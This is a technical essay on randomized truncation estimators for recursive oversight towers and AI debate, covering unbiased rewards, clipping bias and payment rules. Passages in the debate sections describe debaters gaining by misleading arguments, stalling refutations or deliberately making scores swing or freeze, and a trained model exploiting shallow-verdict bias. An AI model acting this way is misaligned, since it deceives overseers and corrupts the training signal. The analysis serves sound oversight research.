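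Bias can also be worth accepting at a fixed depth. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (Şen, Hu and Kuhn, 2026) caps the random number of samples. The cap introduces a bias that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises, and it limits the variance even for rules with kinks. With three nested stages, plain nested sampling needs up to 64 times as much work to halve the error, or 16 times if the rules are smooth. The capped method needs about four times as much, multiplied by a logarithmic factor if the rules have kinks. The power of the logarithm rises with the number of stages, so the work still depends on depth.

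Another possibility is to remove the randomness from the schedule. Sun, Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation*, replace the random number of samples with a fixed plan and show that reaching a given accuracy takes nearly the same amount of computation. They did this because an unpredictable running time would have spoiled the speedup from a quantum computer. A fixed plan would also suit overseers who have a deadline. Sun and colleagues, too, treat the number of nestings as constant.

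Multilevel Picard methods are designed for fixed-point equations such as $f = H(f)$. Each round adds up estimated increments, with many samples for the early increments and few for the later ones. For example, three rounds with a base of four use 64 samples for the first increment, 16 for the second and 4 for the third. Each sample of a later increment runs the procedure again with fewer rounds. The number of rounds is fixed, so the estimate has some bias.

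Giles and colleagues prove that the computation required by a version of this method grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires the average squared influence of level $k$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/k!$, where $k! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times k$. Equations with a time limit can meet this condition because each level uses up some of the remaining time. A hierarchy of overseers might meet it if each level had to work within what was left of a shared allowance. With only a contraction, the influence shrinks much more slowly.

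Noise can also build up when an overseer combines many scores. Hutzenthaler and Nguyen (2025) give an example in *Full history recursive multilevel Picard approximations suffer from the curse of dimensionality* that uses a rule that takes the square root of a sum of squares. The true answer depends on only one coordinate, but the method's error grows faster than any power of the number of coordinates.

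An overseer could make the same mistake when adding up concerns. Suppose there are 100 possible concerns, each with a true size of zero, and helpers estimate each one with a typical error of 0.1. If the overseer combines the estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, it gets about 1 and sees a serious problem where there is none. Even when each helper is nearly right, the overseer can be badly wrong if its rule lets small errors accumulate.

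### Towers with no fixed depth

The closest match to an infinite tower with nonlinear rules is a decision problem that never ends. *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) adapts ideas from multilevel Picard methods to such problems when there are finitely many actions. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) allows infinitely many. In this second paper, the cost of a decision is its immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times a smoothed minimum of later costs, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

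Meunier and colleagues choose the number of levels according to the accuracy they want, so a small error from stopping remains. At each level they estimate the smoothed minimum without bias by randomizing the number of samples, as Syed and Wang do. A fixed number of samples would bias the estimate at every level. Reducing that bias would require more samples at each level as well as more levels, and the total work would grow faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. With unbiased steps, the average number of samples per step stays constant, and the total work grows no faster than a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

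Their proof requires $\gamma L$ to be below 1, where $L$ limits how much a randomized step can amplify differences in its inputs. This contraction condition includes the noise from randomization, so it can be stricter than the condition for the original problem. A tower of overseers could therefore settle on a definite answer and still be too unstable to estimate this way.

Such instability appeared in experiments on a 20-dimensional control problem. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a continuation probability of 0.40, the estimates remained stable as the number of levels grew. Lowering the continuation probability to 0.354, which reduced the average number of samples per step from 6 to 4.4, made the estimates unstable.

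## Can the estimate serve as a verdict or a training reward?

An overseer's score can decide a single case or serve as a reward in training a model. Errors can average out in training, which combines scores from many cases, but not in a single verdict. An estimate too noisy for a verdict may therefore still work as a reward, as long as the training method doesn't change the scores in a way that distorts their average.

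### Scores outside the valid range

In the worked chain, where the estimate is $0.4 + 0.4N$ and the limit answer is 0.8, a quarter of all runs return 1.2 or more. If scores have to lie between 0 and 1, the obvious repair is to replace every result above 1 with 1. The average then falls to

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.4 + \tfrac14 \times 0.8 + \tfrac14 \times 1 = 0.65 ,$$

which is only slightly better than the 0.60 from always stopping at depth 1.

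In the holiday example, a fair coin gives an estimate of 0.80 half the time. The other possible estimates (−0.40, 1.60, 1.12 and 1.28) all fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Clipping them to that range leaves the average at the correct 0.65, but only because the errors at the two ends cancel.

Clipping does much less harm after averaging. The average of 100 runs of the worked chain has a typical error of about 0.06, so it rarely exceeds 1. For a single verdict, however, one deep run would be a better use of the same effort.

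### Why no formula fixes this in general

Jacob and Thiery (2013), in *On nonnegative unbiased estimators*, prove that a better estimator cannot solve the problem without more information. Suppose an algorithm receives independent draws of a random quantity, and the only other information it has is that the quantity's mean is positive. Even with unlimited draws and its own random number generator, no such algorithm can guarantee a result that is never negative and whose expected value equals that mean.

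For example, one source might always report 0.8, while a second reports 0.8 except that once in a million draws it reports about −500,000, which brings its average down to 0.3. An algorithm that usually stops after a few draws will almost always get the same values from both. If its results average 0.8 for the first source, they can average 0.3 for the second only if it returns a huge negative number on the rare occasions when it draws the outlier. Taking more draws does not help, because an even rarer and larger outlier would almost never appear in those either.

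Jacob and Thiery note an exception for approximations that never decrease. If the score never falls as the tower gets deeper, every increment is zero or positive, and so is the estimate. The worked chain meets this condition, but its estimate can still be too high.

Their theorem assumes that the inputs could be any size. Overseers' scores usually have known limits, which makes more possible. If every input lies between $a$ and $b$, there is a nonnegative unbiased estimator for a function $f$ of their average exactly when $f$ is continuous and, for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and whole number $n$,

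$$f(x) \ge \varepsilon \min\big((x-a)^n,\,(b-x)^n\big).$$

In other words, $f$ can reach zero only at the ends of the range, and it can't approach zero too abruptly there. A rule that approves everything above a threshold fails because it jumps. A penalty that is zero for any risk up to 0.5 and then rises also fails, because it is zero across half the range. Random reports from helpers are therefore not enough for an unbiased, nonnegative estimate of the rule or the penalty, even if the reports stay between 0 and 1.

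For functions that qualify, Jacob and Thiery can build the estimator from a Bernoulli factory, a procedure that tosses a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads and uses the results to produce one toss of a coin with probability $f(p)$ of heads. Łatuszyński, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales*, point out that producing a yes or no with the right probability is equivalent to having an unbiased estimate of that probability that always lies between 0 and 1.

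Even doubling a probability is impossible this way if $p$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. When $p$ is 1/4, the estimate should average 1/2, so it must sometimes be 1/2 or lower after a finite number of tosses. The same tosses can still occur as $p$ approaches 1/2, where the estimate should average nearly 1. Higher results can't offset these low ones, because no result may exceed 1. Doubling becomes possible if $p$ stays a known distance below 1/2, but it can take many tosses. If $p$ is at most 0.4, the algorithm that Łatuszyński and colleagues discuss needs at least 32,768 tosses for one result. Jacob and Thiery warn that some of these procedures have an infinite average running time, even though every run ends.

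### Using bounds instead of weights

A tower offers more information than a stream of random reports, because its designer can sometimes put bounds on the limit answer. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe a simple method for this situation, though applying it to overseers is new.

Suppose that no overseer ever lowers their score because a helper's score went up. Running the worked chain from a default of 0 then gives a lower bound at each depth, and a default of 1 gives an upper bound:

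| Depth | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of going deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 |

Before starting, the designer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The verdict is yes if the number is below the lower bound and no if it is above the upper bound. If the number lies between the bounds, the chain goes one level deeper and the designer checks the number again. The chance of continuing past any depth equals the gap between the bounds at that depth. The verdict is yes with probability exactly 0.8, and no result is out of range.

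The average depth is 1, as with the fair coin. The variance is 0.16 instead of 0.32, but each run needs two chains, so variance times work per run is the same. If overseers only repeat what they hear, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 and the procedure never ends.

A random yes is still a strange way to decide whether an action is safe, since the same action would fail the check one time in five. If the rule is to approve anything above 0.5, randomness is unnecessary, because both bounds are above 0.5 at depth 1 and the chain can stop there with the right verdict. But the bounds are hard to trust, because a person who becomes suspicious when a helper is too enthusiastic would violate the assumption behind them.

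### Keeping the negative results

Lyne and colleagues took a different approach and kept the negative estimates. In their simulations, the estimate determined how often to visit each setting of a statistical model's parameters, and nothing can be visited a negative number of times. They therefore sampled according to the absolute value of the estimate, recorded its sign $\sigma_i$ as +1 or −1, and calculated the average of a quantity $h$ as

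$$\frac{\sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} .$$

The estimate is biased in any finite run, but it converges to the right value as the number of samples grows. It becomes very noisy if positive and negative signs nearly cancel. With 55% positive and 45% negative signs, the average sign is 0.1, and the method needs roughly 100 times as many samples as it would if all the signs were positive.

This could help estimate averages, such as how often a policy would cause harm if an AI system chose actions in proportion to their scores. But the system could not use it to choose its next action, because a sample that counts as −1 is not an action anyone can take.

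### Why an unbiased reward can train a model

Training does need only averages, at least in its simplest form. Suppose that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, and that the limit answer $Y(a)$ is the reward it ought to receive. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the expected reward. A standard formula for it is

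$$\nabla_\theta\, E[Y(a)] = E\big[\,Y(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big].$$

The reward appears only as a multiplier. If $Z$ is a random estimate whose average for every answer $a$ is $Y(a)$, then

$$E\big[\,Z\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big] = E\big[\,E[Z \mid a]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big] = \nabla_\theta\, E[Y(a)] .$$

The gradient is therefore unbiased too, and it does not matter that some rewards are negative or above 1. Luo and colleagues use the same property, but they know the reward exactly and estimate $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by random truncation.

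In the holiday example, suppose that a model recommends Bali or Alaska with equal probability, that Alaska always scores 0.50, and that the model's only parameter is the log-odds of choosing Bali. Bali's limit answer is 0.65, so the true gradient is $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$, which favours Bali. If every judgment stops at depth 1, Bali scores 0.20 and the gradient is −0.075, so the model learns to avoid Bali, and more training data makes this worse. With randomized truncation, the gradient averages the true value of 0.0375.

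It is also much noisier. If training subtracts 0.50 from each reward, reducing the standard error of the gradient estimate to half the true gradient's size takes four samples with exact limit answers as rewards and about 160 with fair-coin estimates. The noise also calls for smaller training steps. Beatson and Adams show that the step size with the best guaranteed improvement is inversely proportional to the average squared size of the gradient estimate, which makes it about one-twentieth as large here as with exact rewards.

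Distillation can use unbiased estimates too. If a model learns to predict $Z$ by minimizing the average of $(m - Z)^2$, where $m$ is its prediction, then

$$E\big[(m - Z)^2\big] = (m - Y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z) .$$

The variance does not depend on $m$, so the best prediction is the limit answer. The model's own prediction can stay between 0 and 1 even when its targets do not. Minimizing the absolute error $|m - Z|$ would not work, because it trains the model to predict the median, and in the worked chain every number from 0.4 to 0.8 is a median. Written answers need an extra step because paragraphs cannot be added or subtracted, but the method could apply to the probability that an overseer would give each of several answers.

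### Common training steps that bring the bias back

Many training methods process the rewards before using them. Any step that is not linear in the reward can bring the bias back, as the worked chain shows:

| Step | Result with exact scores | Result with random estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Clip scores at 1 | average 0.80 | average 0.65 |
| Reward 1 if the score is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | average 1 | average 0.5 |
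| Compare with an answer known to score 0.7 | wins every time | wins half the time |
| Take the highest score among ten equally good answers | 0.80 | 1.89 on average |

The last row is a problem for any method that generates several answers and trains on the best one, because the method will often pick the answer whose run happened to go deepest.

Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers is harmless. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) includes a short proof for groups of $G$ answers to the same question. The average includes each answer's own reward, which shrinks the gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ restores it.

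Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, keeps the rare deep runs from counting enough to make up for the shallow ones. In a group of 16, no reward can be more than four standard deviations from the average, no matter how large it is. If one run reaches level 10 and produces a correction with a weight of 1,024, the division shrinks that correction along with everything else in the group.

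One remedy is to choose the scale before seeing the current rewards. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) analyses a method that uses this kind of lagged normalization on randomly shortened responses. Dividing by a fixed scale changes only the magnitude of the average gradient.

Another option is to estimate the divisor's reciprocal without bias. Moka, Kroese and Juneja (2019), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Reciprocal Mean for Non-Negative Random Variables*, study a way to do this when the divisor is an average. Their estimate stays nonnegative if the inputs have a known upper bound. In theory it can be as efficient as dividing by the sample average, but large errors are more common. When they tested a practical version on an event with probability 0.001, its variance times the computation it used was about four times the theoretical optimum. The ordinary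 biased ratio is hard to improve on when the sample is large, since its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Comparisons are also recoverable under some conditions. Suppose that answer A beats answer B with probability $p$, and that the log-odds of winning equal the difference between their scores. The difference is then an infinite sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^m - (1-p)^m}{m} .$$

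*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* builds an estimator of this kind, in which judges keep comparing the same pair until the outcome changes. For example, three wins in a row before a loss count as $1 + 1/2 + 1/3$. The paper shows that adding Russian roulette can reduce the number of comparisons but never the variance. But the estimator depends on the log-odds rule, which comparisons between randomly truncated scores generally don't follow. In the table above, the better answer wins half the time, so the formula would estimate a difference of zero.

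Small details of an algorithm can also change the objective it optimizes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed cutoff instead of a random one. With $N$ attempts per question, its basic gradient estimator is unbiased for an objective truncated at order $N$. The practical version subtracts a baseline and sets the gradient to zero when every attempt fails, which lowers the order to $N-1$.

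### Letting the trained model supply the defaults

Much of the noise comes from starting with a poor default. If developers are training a model to predict the limit answer, that model can supply the defaults, and the noise falls as the model improves. This derivation is new, although Beatson and Adams suggested similar future work, using a model that predicts the limit to make a sequence converge faster.

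Let $f$ be the model's current list of answers and $H(f)$ the answers of an overseer who consults it. Let $D$ be the largest gap between the two lists. For a contraction with constant $c$, the earlier bound on the increments becomes

$$|\Delta_k| \le c^k D .$$

Halving $D$ halves this bound on every increment. At the fixed point, where $H(f) = f$, all the increments are zero. A contraction has the same limit answer for every default, so the model's prediction target stays the same as the model changes during training.

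In the worked chain, a model that answers $0.8 - e$ gives the estimate $0.8 - 0.5e + 0.5eN$ with a fair coin, which has a variance of $0.5e^2$:

| Model's answer | Estimate | Variance | Chance of a result above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 + 0.40N$ | 0.320 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | $0.60 + 0.20N$ | 0.080 | 1/8 |
| 0.7 | $0.75 + 0.05N$ | 0.005 | 1/64 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Invalid scores become rarer too, so an estimate that is useless as a verdict early in training may be acceptable later.

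Plain distillation trains the model on $H(f)$. If $H$ is a contraction, the model also approaches the limit answer, but training errors can build up. Suppose each overseer reports 0.08 plus 0.9 times the helper's score, so the limit answer is again 0.8, and the model always ends up 0.02 below its training target. The overseer passes on 90% of the model's error, and the next round of training adds another 0.02. The error settles at $0.02/(1 - 0.9) = 0.20$, and the model outputs 0.60. If the targets are instead unbiased estimates of the limit answer, errors don't carry over between rounds, and the error stays at 0.02.

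Most of that improvement, however, comes from looking deeper, whether or not the depth is random. With $r = 0.9$, the average run goes nine levels deep, and once the model's error has fallen to 0.02, the targets have a standard deviation of about 0.019. Always stopping at depth 9 would leave a final error of about 0.031, with no noise in the targets.

Zero variance does not prove that the model is right, because the noise also disappears at a bad fixed point, such as answering 150 for 100 + 100. A better default cannot make an infinite variance finite. In the worked chain, a better default multiplies every increment by the same factor, so the continuation probability must still exceed $c^2$.

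Luo and colleagues had a similar arrangement in SUMO, where a second network, the encoder, proposes samples for the estimator. The choice of encoder does not affect the estimator's average, so they trained the encoder only to reduce the variance. They clipped the encoder's gradients because these were sometimes very large. The clipping biased the encoder's training but left the estimate unbiased.

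### Experiments in which the bias mattered

The first of these experiments on training neural networks used sequences. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, so an early step can affect errors much later. Calculating the exact gradient means working backwards through the whole sequence. The usual shortcut, truncated backpropagation, works backwards only a fixed number of steps and leaves out effects that span more steps than that.

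Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, cut the sequence at random points instead. If the chance of a cut at some step is $c_t$, they multiply the gradient that passes through by $1/(1-c_t)$. They tested this on a row of 23 simulated agents who pass signals along. Raising a parameter has a positive effect through the nearest ten agents and a larger but later negative effect through the other 13. Fixed truncation at 10 or 100 steps gave the gradient the wrong sign, and training diverged. Random truncation converged in all five runs, with an average of 16 steps between cuts. Fixed truncation at 200 steps converged faster, because the random cuts add noise to a problem that otherwise has none.

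On a standard collection of English text, the random method needed 1.40 bits to predict each character and fixed truncation needed 1.43, both with an average length of 50 steps. Fixed truncation did better on the training data, so part of the random method's advantage could come from the extra noise preventing overfitting. Other researchers had reported between 1.26 and 1.38 bits with similar networks.

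Tallec and Ollivier also found that a constant chance of cutting makes the weights grow exponentially with segment length. They lowered the chance as a segment got longer, so that the weights grew only as a power of its length. The same schedule would suit a tower whose increments shrink slowly, if the longer runs were feasible.

Luo and colleagues show that a model can learn to exploit the bias. In one experiment, they trained a model to match a funnel-shaped distribution, which involved lowering an estimate of the log-probability it assigned to its own samples. The usual estimate is too low on average. Unless the estimate used many samples, training eventually increased that error instead of improving the model, driving the estimate toward minus infinity. Training with SUMO was noisy but converged.

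A model trained on depth-1 verdicts would have a similar opportunity, since it would lose no reward for flaws that only a deeper level could find. Randomized truncation counts those flaws in full on average. But with a fair coin, only one run in 1,024 reaches depth 10, so training could continue for a long time before a flaw at that depth had any effect.

### Experiments in which variance cancelled the gain

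When the usual, biased method was already fairly good, SUMO helped only a little. On images of handwritten digits, SUMO's test loss was 85.09, compared with 85.28 for the usual method, when both used an average of five terms. With an average of 50 terms, the losses were 84.40 and 84.50. Luo and colleagues suggest that with more computation, SUMO's variance may matter more than the usual method's remaining bias. They also clipped very large gradients in these tests, which reintroduced a little bias.

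Beatson and Adams ran three experiments. In the first, they inferred the parameters of a predator–prey model from five noisy observations. The single-term estimator did better than the full calculation for the same amount of computation, but some Russian roulette runs seemed to reach the same biased solution as a short fixed truncation. In the second, they tuned the learning rate of a small image classifier. The single-term estimator converged faster than any fixed truncation, while Russian roulette converged very poorly. The full calculation took much longer but ended with a slightly lower loss.

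In their third experiment, Beatson and Adams trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on text from Wikipedia. The program measured the efficiency of its estimators during training and could switch back to the full 257-step calculation. Randomization helped at first, but the program later switched back, and from then on it was slightly slower than an ordinary run because the measurements took time. Beatson and Adams suspected that their assumptions about how the increments are correlated don't suit such large models.

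Potapczynski and colleagues found that removing the bias was worthwhile for the equation solver described earlier but not for random features. On one dataset, the unbiased solver nearly matched exact training after about 100 steps, while the truncated solver diverged. With random features, the unbiased method found better solutions but took 100 to 1,000 times as long, which they considered impractical.

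Removing the bias also required the solver to find three solutions per step instead of two, because one part of the gradient contains the same solution twice and needs two independent estimates of it.

### Recent work with language models

Recent work on language models applies the same weights along the length of a response. *PS-PPO* generates the whole response but uses only a random first part of it for the update. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* saves more computation by not generating the rest. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model provides a training signal for each token (a word or part of a word). The signal for one token does not depend on later tokens, so stopping early leaves the earlier signals unchanged. In a tower, a deeper level can change every score above it, so a tower requires calculating increments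 instead. Responses also end on their own, so there is no infinite sum that might fail to converge.

Looped language models are closer to a tower in structure. They repeatedly pass their internal state through the same layers before they produce a word, and some train with a random number of passes. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) draws this number from a distribution that gives a few examples many more passes than the rest. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses one random number of passes for each training step, up to 16 or 32.

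Both models are trained to minimize the average loss over the sampled depths, without reweighting, so that they work at any of those depths. Neither is trained to target the result of infinitely many passes. A tower trained this way would similarly learn to give reasonable answers at several depths, and the shallow ones would count most if they were sampled most often.

Both models also calculate gradients through only the last few passes. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) notes that this saves memory and computation but biases the gradients, and that the result can be read as a truncated infinite series. Forsythe and Leibler sampled the same kind of series at random to invert a matrix, so random truncation could in principle remove the bias.

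There may be little to gain. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) cites results for a 400-million-parameter model. Using only the last pass made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, 15% worse, but with four or more passes the difference was within 1%.

These savings would not carry over to a tower of overseers. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that truncating the gradient limits the memory needed for training, but the model must still run every forward pass. In recursive oversight, the forward passes are the consultations, and they use most of the compute.

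## How does random stopping change the incentives in a debate?

Unlike the overseers in a tower, who have no stake in when the consultation stops, debaters are trying to win. Changing how a debate ends and how they are rewarded can therefore change what they argue.

Suppose that Alice and Bob defend different answers and each make one statement per round. Let $J_k$ be the score the judge would give the transcript after round $k$, from 0 if Bob's answer looks right to 1 if Alice's does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies debates that similarly reward debaters according to the judge's final belief, but after a fixed number of rounds. Here, the first round always takes place, and after each round the debate continues with probability $r$. If $N$ is the last round, then $P(N \ge k) = r^{k-1}$.

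### Paying the final score

The simplest payment rule gives Alice the score at the moment the debate stops, $J_N$, and gives Bob $1 - J_N$. Alice's expected pay is

$$(1-r)\,\big(J_1 + rJ_2 + r^2J_3 + \dots\big).$$

This is a discounted sum, in which each round counts $r$ times as much as the one before. Economists use the same equivalence in laboratory experiments because subjects can't play a game forever. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) trace the method to Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who proposed it in 1978.

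Discounting rewards Alice for being persuasive early. Suppose she can choose between an honest argument, which takes four rounds to explain properly, and a misleading one, which Bob takes four rounds to refute:

| Last round | Chance with a fair coin | Score if honest | Score if misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 or later | 1/8 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

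With a fair coin, Alice averages 0.44 with the honest argument and 0.69 with the misleading one. Honesty gives her the higher average score only if $r$ is above about 0.70, which makes the average debate at least 3.3 rounds long. If the honest argument took ten rounds, and scored 0.40 against the misleading argument's 0.80 until then, $r$ would have to be above 0.89. Whatever $r$ the designer chooses, some honest arguments will take too many rounds to score better on average than misleading ones.

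The rule also rewards stalling. If Alice can delay Bob's refutation by one round, she keeps a score of 0.60 instead of 0.20 whenever the debate ends in round 4. With a fair coin, the delay adds 0.025 to her expected score.

Random stopping has an advantage over a known length. Abram Demski, in *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), pointed out that debaters who know which round is the last can make claims in it that nobody has time to refute. One round earlier, they can make claims that take two rounds to refute, and so on. He suggested ending debates at random with a constant probability, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny.

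In reply to Demski, Christiano proposed a judging rule that relies on the debate having a known length. If nobody challenges a claim with $T$ rounds left, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it for $T-1$ rounds. A random ending makes the lack of a challenge harder to interpret, because a debater may leave a false claim alone if refuting it would probably take too long.

Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that when an experimental game stops at random, paying players for just the last round is the only scheme that reproduces a discounted game whatever their attitudes to risk. Paying for a randomly chosen round that was played favours early rounds more than discounting does. At the start of a game with a discount factor of 0.95, it makes a constant stream of pay worth less than 30% of its value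 in the discounted game.

Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2025), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, also find that last-round payment is robust to risk attitudes in theory. In their experiments, however, people seemed to look furthest ahead when they were paid for every round. Paying the final score is therefore a sound way to create a discounted game, at least in theory, but an overseer who wants the limiting verdict needs a different game.

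### Making the debate longer

Discounting weakens as $r$ approaches 1. If both debaters keep their strategies fixed and the scores converge, Alice's expected payoff approaches the limiting score. But debaters may change strategies as debates get longer, so this does not establish whether the value of the game (the expected payoff when both sides play optimally) also converges.

Lloyd Shapley's theory of stochastic games, from 1953, addresses this kind of problem. Two players with opposite interests make choices that determine both the current payoff and the next state of the game. In Shapley's model, every move has some chance of ending the game. If that chance is $\lambda = 1 - r$, the value of state $\omega$ in the corresponding discounted game satisfies

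$$v(\omega) = \max_x \min_y \Big\{\lambda\, g(x,y,\omega) + (1-\lambda)\,E\big[v(\omega')\big]\Big\},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' possibly random choices, $g$ is the payoff and $\omega'$ is the next state. Any disagreement about the value of the next state shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$, so the right-hand side is a contraction and the value is unique. Random stopping can thus give a debate a definite value even when the argument itself would never settle.

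Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that, in games with finitely many states and choices, these values converge as the stopping probability falls to zero. The values for fixed lengths converge to the same limit as the games get longer. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved a stronger result, that each player has strategies that are nearly optimal in every sufficiently long game (described in Ziliotto 2014, *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*). If a debate met these conditions, the exact stopping probability would hardly matter once it was small enough.

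Debates may not meet the conditions for convergence. If statements have a maximum length, each debater has finitely many choices, but the transcript keeps growing, so the number of possible states is infinite. It would be finite if the judge remembered only a limited summary, such as which claims on a fixed list still stood. Debaters also cannot see exactly what the judge thinks, and Ziliotto notes that convergence can fail when players have imperfect information about the state.

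Even when the values converge, the result may be useless. Suppose the debaters take turns, with one statement per round, and whoever spoke last always looks right. The scores then alternate between 1 and 0, as in the tower of critics. If Alice speaks first, her expected score is $1/(1+r)$, which is 0.67 with a fair coin and 0.53 with $r = 0.9$. It approaches 0.5, a draw, as $r$ approaches 1. A losing debater who can always find another reply therefore has a good reason to keep talking.

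Ziliotto uses the same alternating sequence to show that spreading the weight thinly over many rounds is not enough. If one rule counts only odd rounds and another counts only even rounds, their results always differ by 1. If a designer randomized the number of complete exchanges, with Bob always replying last, Bob would win every time. The draw depends on letting the debate stop after either side's statement.

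Vigeral (2013) constructs a game in which the values never converge, in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and No Asymptotic Value*. The game has only four states, two of which the players can never leave. Each player chooses a number from an interval, and small changes in these numbers cause only small changes in the probability of moving to another state. But these probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the numbers approach zero, and the values oscillate too.

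According to Vigeral, one can build a game in which the first player can guarantee a payoff of 1 over 100 or 10,000 rounds, while the second can hold it to −1 over 1,000 or 100,000. If a debate behaved like this, the favoured side would keep changing as the debate got longer. Nobody appears to have found such a debate, but a designer cannot rule one out by making $r$ closer to 1.

### Paying the reweighted changes

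The Russian roulette estimator suggests another payment rule, in which Alice receives the first score plus the reweighted later changes:

$$Z = J_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{N} \frac{J_k - J_{k-1}}{P(N \ge k)} .$$

Bob receives $1 - Z$. No published work appears to analyse this rule for debates, and the derivation that follows is new.

Fix a strategy for each debater, and suppose that their scores converge to $J_\infty$ and that the expected sum of the absolute changes is finite. If the debaters do not know $N$, it has no effect on what they say before the debate stops. The earlier proof of unbiasedness therefore applies, and

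$$E[Z] = E[J_\infty] .$$

The incentives also have to stay the same during the debate. Suppose that round $m$ is about to begin, for some $m$ of at least 2. The debaters know that $N \ge m$, so the chance of reaching a later round $k$ is now $P(N \ge k)/P(N \ge m)$. Given the transcript so far, Alice's expected further pay is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{\infty} \frac{E[J_k - J_{k-1}]}{P(N \ge k)} \cdot \frac{P(N \ge k)}{P(N \ge m)} = \frac{E[J_\infty] - J_{m-1}}{P(N \ge m)} .$$

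This is what she could still gain in the infinite debate, multiplied by $1/P(N \ge m)$. Neither $J_{m-1}$ nor the multiplier depends on what she does next, so she ranks her options as she would in the infinite debate. The same is true for Bob, whose payoff has the opposite sign.

With a fair coin, Alice's two strategies now pay as follows:

| Last round | Chance | Pay if honest | Pay if misleading |
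|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 or later | 1/8 | 4.40 | −3.10 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Alice's average reward is higher when she argues honestly, although the misleading argument still gets her a higher reward in three debates out of four. A training method would need about 28 debates with each strategy before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. Alice no longer gains anything on average by delaying Bob's refutation by a round.

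The rule also extends a result about fixed-length debates. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* shows that, in its simple model, an $N$-round debate rewards the true answer if it depends on at most $N$ facts, because either debater can reveal them all. If the rule reweights changes in the debaters' payoffs, the number of rounds no longer has to be chosen to fit the question. Once a debater has revealed every relevant fact, the judge's belief is correct and stops changing, so the expected payoff is the same as with full information.

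A drawback of matching the infinite debate is that such a debate may have no best strategy. Suppose Alice scores 0 until she presents her main argument in round $k$, and $1 - 1/k$ from then on. Under the reweighted rule, waiting one more round always increases her expected reward, but waiting forever earns her nothing. If her reward is instead her final score and $r = 0.9$, she does best to present the argument in round 4.

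### How the reweighted rule can fail

The derivation requires the scores to converge, but a losing debater may have no incentive to let them. Suppose Bob can move the score up and down by 0.1 in every round, perhaps by raising a striking objection and then withdrawing it. With a fair coin, the change in round 11 is multiplied by 1,024, so that round alone changes Alice's reward by about 102. The scores never converge, and neither debater's average reward is well defined.

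Shrinking swings can cause the same problem. Suppose the score changes by $1/k$ in round $k$, in alternating directions, scaled to fit the range of scores. The scores converge, but the absolute changes sum to infinity. With a fair coin, the average absolute payment is then infinite too.

As a safeguard, the designer could freeze the score once its total movement reaches some limit, such as 5. This keeps the sum of absolute changes finite, but Bob could deliberately reach the limit to freeze the score at a moment that suited him. Pilot debates would not solve the problem either, because debaters could learn to make the changes shrink more slowly after the designer has chosen $r$.

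Clipping Alice's reward to between 0 and 1 would bring back the bias, as it does for overseers' scores. In the example, she would then average 0.48 for honesty and 0.59 for the misleading argument, so she would again have an incentive to mislead.

Risk aversion can also distort the choice. Suppose that Alice's satisfaction from a payment $z$ is $1 - e^{-z}$, a standard way to model someone who values each extra unit less than the one before. The honest strategy pays 0.90 on average but is worth the same to her as a guaranteed payment of 0.51, so she would prefer a bland answer that always scores 0.60. Paying her in chances to win a fixed prize normally removes this effect, but here it would require a 440% chance of winning, which is impossible.

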